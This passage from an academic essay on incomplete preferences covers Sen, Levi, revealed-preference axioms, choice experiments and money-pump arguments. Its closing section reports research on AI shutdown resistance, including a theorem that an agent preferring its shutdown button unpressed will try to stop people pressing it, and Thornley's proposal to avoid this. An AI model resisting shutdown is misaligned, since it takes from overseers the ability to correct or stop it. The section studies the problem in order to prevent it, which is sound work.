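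Levi's point and footnote 43 of Sen's paper are both correct, though they seem to conflict. In the footnote, Sen says that when R is transitive, the maximal options are those that come out best under some complete ordering compatible with R. Here R leaves all three options unranked, so every ordering of them is compatible with it, including one that puts c first, then a, then b. No weighting produces that ordering, because c would have to beat a, which requires w below 0.4, and also b, which requires w above 0.6. Levi himself points out the equivalence that Sen states, but objects that it ignores everything in the scores except the order in which they rank the options.

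The disagreement therefore depends on what information the chooser has. If she has scores and a range of weights, she knows that no single option beats c at every weight, but that at each weight either a or b does. R leaves this out because it only compares options two at a time. Even if she is unsure of the right weight, c still isn't best, because averaging over the possible weights only gives another weight in the range. Ashraf, however, may have no scores for cities and lives. If all he has is a transitive partial ranking, the only complete evaluations he can consult are the orderings compatible with it, and Levi's test then permits exactly the same options as Sen's.

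Someone might still want c because it guarantees a reasonable amount of both values. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin recommend choosing the option with the highest minimum expected utility, which here is c. Levi would allow this rule only for deciding between options that have already passed his test. The statistician Peter Walley, who also accepts maximality, noted that the two tests agree if the chooser can randomize. Tossing a coin between a and b gives an expected score of 5 on each value, which beats c on both, so c is no longer maximal. Levi replies that most real menus don't include such lotteries. A person who cares about the guarantee may not want one anyway, since after the toss she gets nothing on one of the values.

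Sen (2004), in *Incompleteness and Reasoned Choice*, and Levi (2004), in *Amartya Sen*, discussed the subject in consecutive papers in *Synthese*. In his 2016 lecture, Sen credits Levi with seeing that incompleteness leaves a big question about what one should do, but maintains that we can't determine by reasoning alone which maximal option to choose. That may be true for Ashraf, but it is too strong a claim for the chooser with the scores, because she can reason her way to rejecting c.

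Seamus Bradley defends maximality by pointing out that Levi's rule violates condition γ, which maximality always satisfies. Levi's rule can allow option c when the only alternative is a, and when the only alternative is b, but rule it out when both are available. This argument is weaker than it looks, especially for anyone who accepts Sen's view that violating such a condition isn't irrational in itself. Levi can explain the violation, since c is best on some weightings when compared with a, on different weightings when compared with b, and on none when all three options are present.

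Bradley's other argument is harder to answer. It involves two bets on a coin of completely unknown bias. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a penny whatever happens. The second looks like a bad choice, but it is better if the coin is certain to land tails, so both maximality and Levi's rule permit it. Bradley concludes that being maximal is necessary for a rational choice but not sufficient, a weaker claim than Sen's. On this view, c has only passed a first test, and a chooser who knows the scores has good reason to reject it at the next step.

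## Telling incomplete preferences from inconsistent ones

A maximizer with incomplete preferences can look inconsistent to anyone who sees only what she chooses. Suppose the canteen's dishes are plain curry (x), curry with a roll (w), plain fish (y) and fish with chips (z). The woman prefers curry with a roll to plain curry, and fish with chips to plain fish, but she can't rank either curry against either fish. So wPx and zPy, and every other pair is unranked. If the canteen has no rolls one day and no chips the next, her maximal sets are

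M({x, y, z}) = {x, z} and M({w, x, y}) = {w, y}.

On the first day she would accept plain curry but not plain fish, and on the second day the reverse. Both plain dishes were on the menu both days, so her choices violate WARP. Yet her preferences never changed. Each day she rejected a plain dish only because a better version of it was available.

She still satisfies α and γ, as every maximizer does, because optimizing under R⁺ reproduces her choices. The woman who leaves the last mango violates both. So if an observer could see every option a person would accept from every menu, a violation of α or γ would show that the person isn't maximizing any fixed preference, complete or incomplete. A violation of WARP alone might only mean that some options are unranked. Satisfying α and γ doesn't prove that a person's preferences are fixed, because they can change with the menu without affecting what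 the person chooses.

### A weaker axiom than WARP

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, replaced WARP with a condition that this woman can meet. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, state the two conditions in a way that makes them easy to compare. Her choices reveal that x is not inferior to y if she accepts x from some menu that also contains y. Then, for any option x on a menu S:

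- WARP, in its stronger form, requires her to accept x from S if her choices reveal that x is not inferior to *at least one* option she accepts from S.
- The weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority, or WARNI, requires this only if her choices reveal that x is not inferior to *any* option she accepts from S.

The woman's choice on the second day reveals that plain fish is not inferior to plain curry. Since she accepts plain curry on the first day, WARP requires her to accept plain fish then too. WARNI doesn't, because she also accepts fish with chips on the first day, and she never accepts plain fish when fish with chips is available.

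Eliaz and Ok proved that a person's choices satisfy WARNI if and only if the options chosen from each menu are the maximal ones under some transitive, possibly incomplete preference. This is a stricter test than α and γ together. Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad and salad to omelette, but can't rank soup against omelette. He accepts only soup from the full menu, and either soup or omelette when salad is unavailable. His choices satisfy α and γ, but they violate WARNI because he rejects omelette from the full menu even though it is not inferior to soup, the only dish he accepts there. His preferences are not transitive, since transitivity would put soup above omelette.

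### Undecided or indifferent

Someone who finds two dishes equally good will take either, and so will someone who can't rank them. To separate the two cases, Eliaz and Ok look at how each dish compares with other options. They count two dishes as equally good only if every option better than one is also better than the other, and every option worse than one is also worse than the other.

An observer can test whether two options are unranked by slightly improving one of them, as the bread roll improves the curry without making it better than the plain fish. If someone prefers neither x nor y, and still doesn't prefer a slightly improved x⁺ to y, then x and y are unranked. Ok and Tserenjigmid suggest using a small sum of money as the improvement.

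The test works only if the chooser also faces a suitable third option. Suppose that Ashraf, who cannot rank saving Nineveh against saving a thousand people, only ever faces other options that are far worse than both. He then ranks both above everything else, and Eliaz and Ok's definition wrongly classifies him as indifferent. To detect his indecision, someone would have to offer him an option slightly better than one of the two, such as saving Nineveh and one of the thousand people.

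A person with a poor palate can also pass the test. Suppose a man judges food only by taste, but doesn't notice differences of 1.5 points or less. Three dishes score 0, 1 and 2. He prefers the dish that scores 2 to the one that scores 0, but can't tell the middle dish from either. He behaves as if he had an incomplete preference, though he has no conflicting values. Ok and Tserenjigmid find that two well-known models of random choice, including Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, produce choices that fit a threshold of this kind.

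Such a threshold can't explain all the woman's preferences together. If chips improve the fish by more than 1.5 points and a roll improves the curry by more than 1.5, the two improved dishes together score over 3 points more than the two plain ones. So either fish with chips beats plain curry by more than 1.5 points, or curry with a roll beats plain fish by that much. She would therefore prefer one of the improved dishes to the plain version of the other, but she doesn't. Her difficulty must be something other than a failure to notice small differences on one scale.

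### When an observer sees only one pick

So far the observer has known every dish the woman would accept, but usually an observer sees only the dish she takes. Suppose she can't rank fish against curry but prefers both to soup. She takes curry when all three are available and fish when the soup runs out. Her maximal set is {fish, curry} both times, and she just picks a different member of it. But to an observer who sees only what she takes, she seems to violate α, because she takes curry from the larger menu and not from the smaller one.

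The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict in Sen's paper. He keeps α for maximizing choice on page 766 but drops it in footnote 42. Both can be right, because α holds for the set of maximal options but can fail for the single options that a person picks from it.

A diner who is indifferent, or whose preferences depend on the menu, could make the same two picks. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will seem irrational to an observer, since she may choose at random and later reverse her choice. They are thinking of people who compare pairs of chatbot answers to provide training data and usually have to pick one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes the related criticism that forced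 comparisons give a choice made under conflict the same authority as a decisive judgement.

One remedy is to watch the person choose from the same menu many times. Ok and Tserenjigmid treat every option she picks at least once as acceptable, and then apply the tests above. In one of their examples, a person picks x half the time when the alternative is y, and half the time when it is z, but always picks y over z. It makes more sense to say that she can't rank x against y or z than that she is indifferent. If she were indifferent, x would be as good as y and as good as z, so y and z would be equally good, which conflicts with her always picking y over z.

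But the method treats an option as acceptable even if it was chosen only in a rare slip. Someone who picks x over y 99 times out of 100 probably prefers x and picked y once by mistake or in an odd mood. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for explaining choices by indifference or indecision.

### Letting people decline to choose

Another remedy is to let people avoid choosing. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews with five similarly priced headsets that had different strengths. One group had to pick a headset from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide later, which could cost them £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice could cost £4 or £6. Each subject made a final choice from one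 menu drawn at random, and one subject in four won the headset they had chosen.

When they did choose, the subjects who could defer were generally more consistent than those who had to choose. A model of incomplete preferences fitted most of those who deferred at least once better than standard utility maximization did. The subjects who deferred also scored higher for indecisiveness on a personality questionnaire, and in the group that had to choose, indecisive people were more likely to make inconsistent choices. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in ordinary choice experiments comes from making undecided people choose.

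Subjects in the first experiment could try the headsets before making their final choice, so another possible explanation is that they deferred to get more information. The second experiment removed that opportunity. Costa-Gomes and colleagues still accept that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

In their model, a person chooses an optimal option if the menu has one and otherwise defers, whereas Sen's maximizer picks any maximal option. The two accounts are compatible because waiting has different consequences in different situations. Someone who can postpone the decision for 50p may hold out for an optimal option, but Buridan's ass would starve if it waited, so it has reason to pick a maximal one.

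Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, went further by letting subjects select several options at once. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20, and each subject made 50 decisions from menus of two, three or four pairs. In the forced-choice treatment, which Gerasimou (2021) had already described in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, subjects had to select at least one pair. In the free-choice treatment, they could also avoid or delay choosing at a small expected cost.

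The payment rule gave subjects a reason to be careful. At the end, each subject saw one of their menus again. Those who had selected some but not all of the options could take one they had selected and keep all their cash, or switch to another option and lose some of it. Those who had selected everything received an option at random. Selecting everything was therefore safe for someone who was indifferent, but risky for someone who liked one option less than the rest. Undecided subjects could defer instead.

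Gerasimou compared each subject's decisions with utility maximization and two models of incomplete preferences, using a measure of fit that allows for several selections. The choices of about 55% of subjects fit one of the three models well, with utility maximization the best explanation for 33% and incomplete preferences for 22%. Many of the incomplete preferences he recovered also showed the predicted differences between indifference and indecision. He says this is the first empirical evidence of those differences.

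On these figures, incomplete preferences explain some of the behaviour that looks inconsistent under utility theory, but not most of it. Utility maximization was not the best fit for about two-thirds of subjects, and incomplete preferences account for only about a third of that group. The rest, 45% of the whole sample, fitted none of the models well, so their behaviour still needs another explanation.

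### A series of swaps

Someone with incomplete preferences may do badly over a series of choices even if each one is reasonable. Suppose the woman has curry with a roll. A friend offers to swap it for plain fish, and she accepts because she doesn't rank either above the other. He then offers plain curry for the fish, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has the curry without the roll, which is worse than what she started with.

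The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives an argument of this form for completeness in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. The usual money pump works on people with cyclic preferences. They strictly prefer what they are offered at every step, so they will pay a little for each swap and end up where they began with less money. The woman has no such reason to swap and may refuse either offer, so her preferences allow the loss but don't require it. The argument against her therefore needs a further premise, that rational preferences shouldn't permit a series of choices that leads to a foreseeable loss.

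The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that people with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses if they keep what they have unless they are offered something better. The woman would then have kept her curry and roll. In 2023 Sami Petersen defended a less restrictive policy. An agent may swap between unranked options but won't take one that is worse than something it has already passed up. The woman may then take the fish, but she must afterwards refuse the plain curry, because it is worse than the curry and roll she gave up.

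Critics reply that this policy makes her act as if her preferences were complete. After the first swap she refuses to exchange fish for plain curry, just as she would if she preferred the fish. That is true of this series of swaps, but if she had started with fish and chips and swapped it for plain curry, the same policy would require her to refuse plain fish. A single complete ranking can't put plain fish both above and below plain curry.

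The reply is stronger if all her choices belong to one long series. If she remembers every option she has passed up and never takes anything worse than one of them, she will have less and less freedom to choose between unranked options. For someone who spends years trading a single asset, this could leave very little of the original incompleteness. But Tuesday's lunch doesn't replace Monday's, so she loses nothing if she turns down curry with a roll on Monday and has plain curry on Tuesday.

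Petersen's policy also makes it harder to tell that the chooser's preferences are incomplete rather than inconsistent. Whether she will exchange plain fish for plain curry depends on what she gave up earlier, so someone who sees only the current offer may think her preferences have changed. To see that they haven't, the observer needs to know how she got the fish, which is part of what Sen calls the comprehensive outcome.

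### Incomplete preferences in AI research

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes and criticizes this proposal. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is menu-independence, which, as Thorstad notes, Sen's 1993 paper challenges. Thornley's proposed agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, so it doesn't rank a longer run against a shorter one. He and his colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random between shorter and longer games. Thorstad thinks the theorem doesn't show that catastrophic resistance to shutdown is likely,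 because a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and because an agent may give weight to what people want. He also objects that the agent keeps choosing at random however many more coins the longer game offers. The woman in the canteen, by contrast, would presumably choose the curry if it were improved enough.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether the choices of seven language models fit a single ranking plus random noise. They had the models choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. If A wins at least half the time against B, and B at least half the time against C, then a single ranking with independent noise implies that A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The models broke this rule too often for noise to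 explain, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better. But a single incomplete preference can also break the rule. In Ok and Tserenjigmid's example, x beats y half the time and y always beats z, so the rule implies that x always beats z, but x wins only half the time. Chawla and colleagues forced a choice from every pair, and they count a choice as noise when a model responds that it can't decide and is picking at random. To tell a mixture of rankings from an incomplete one, an experimenter could record those responses separately and then check whether the model can decide after a small improvement to one option.
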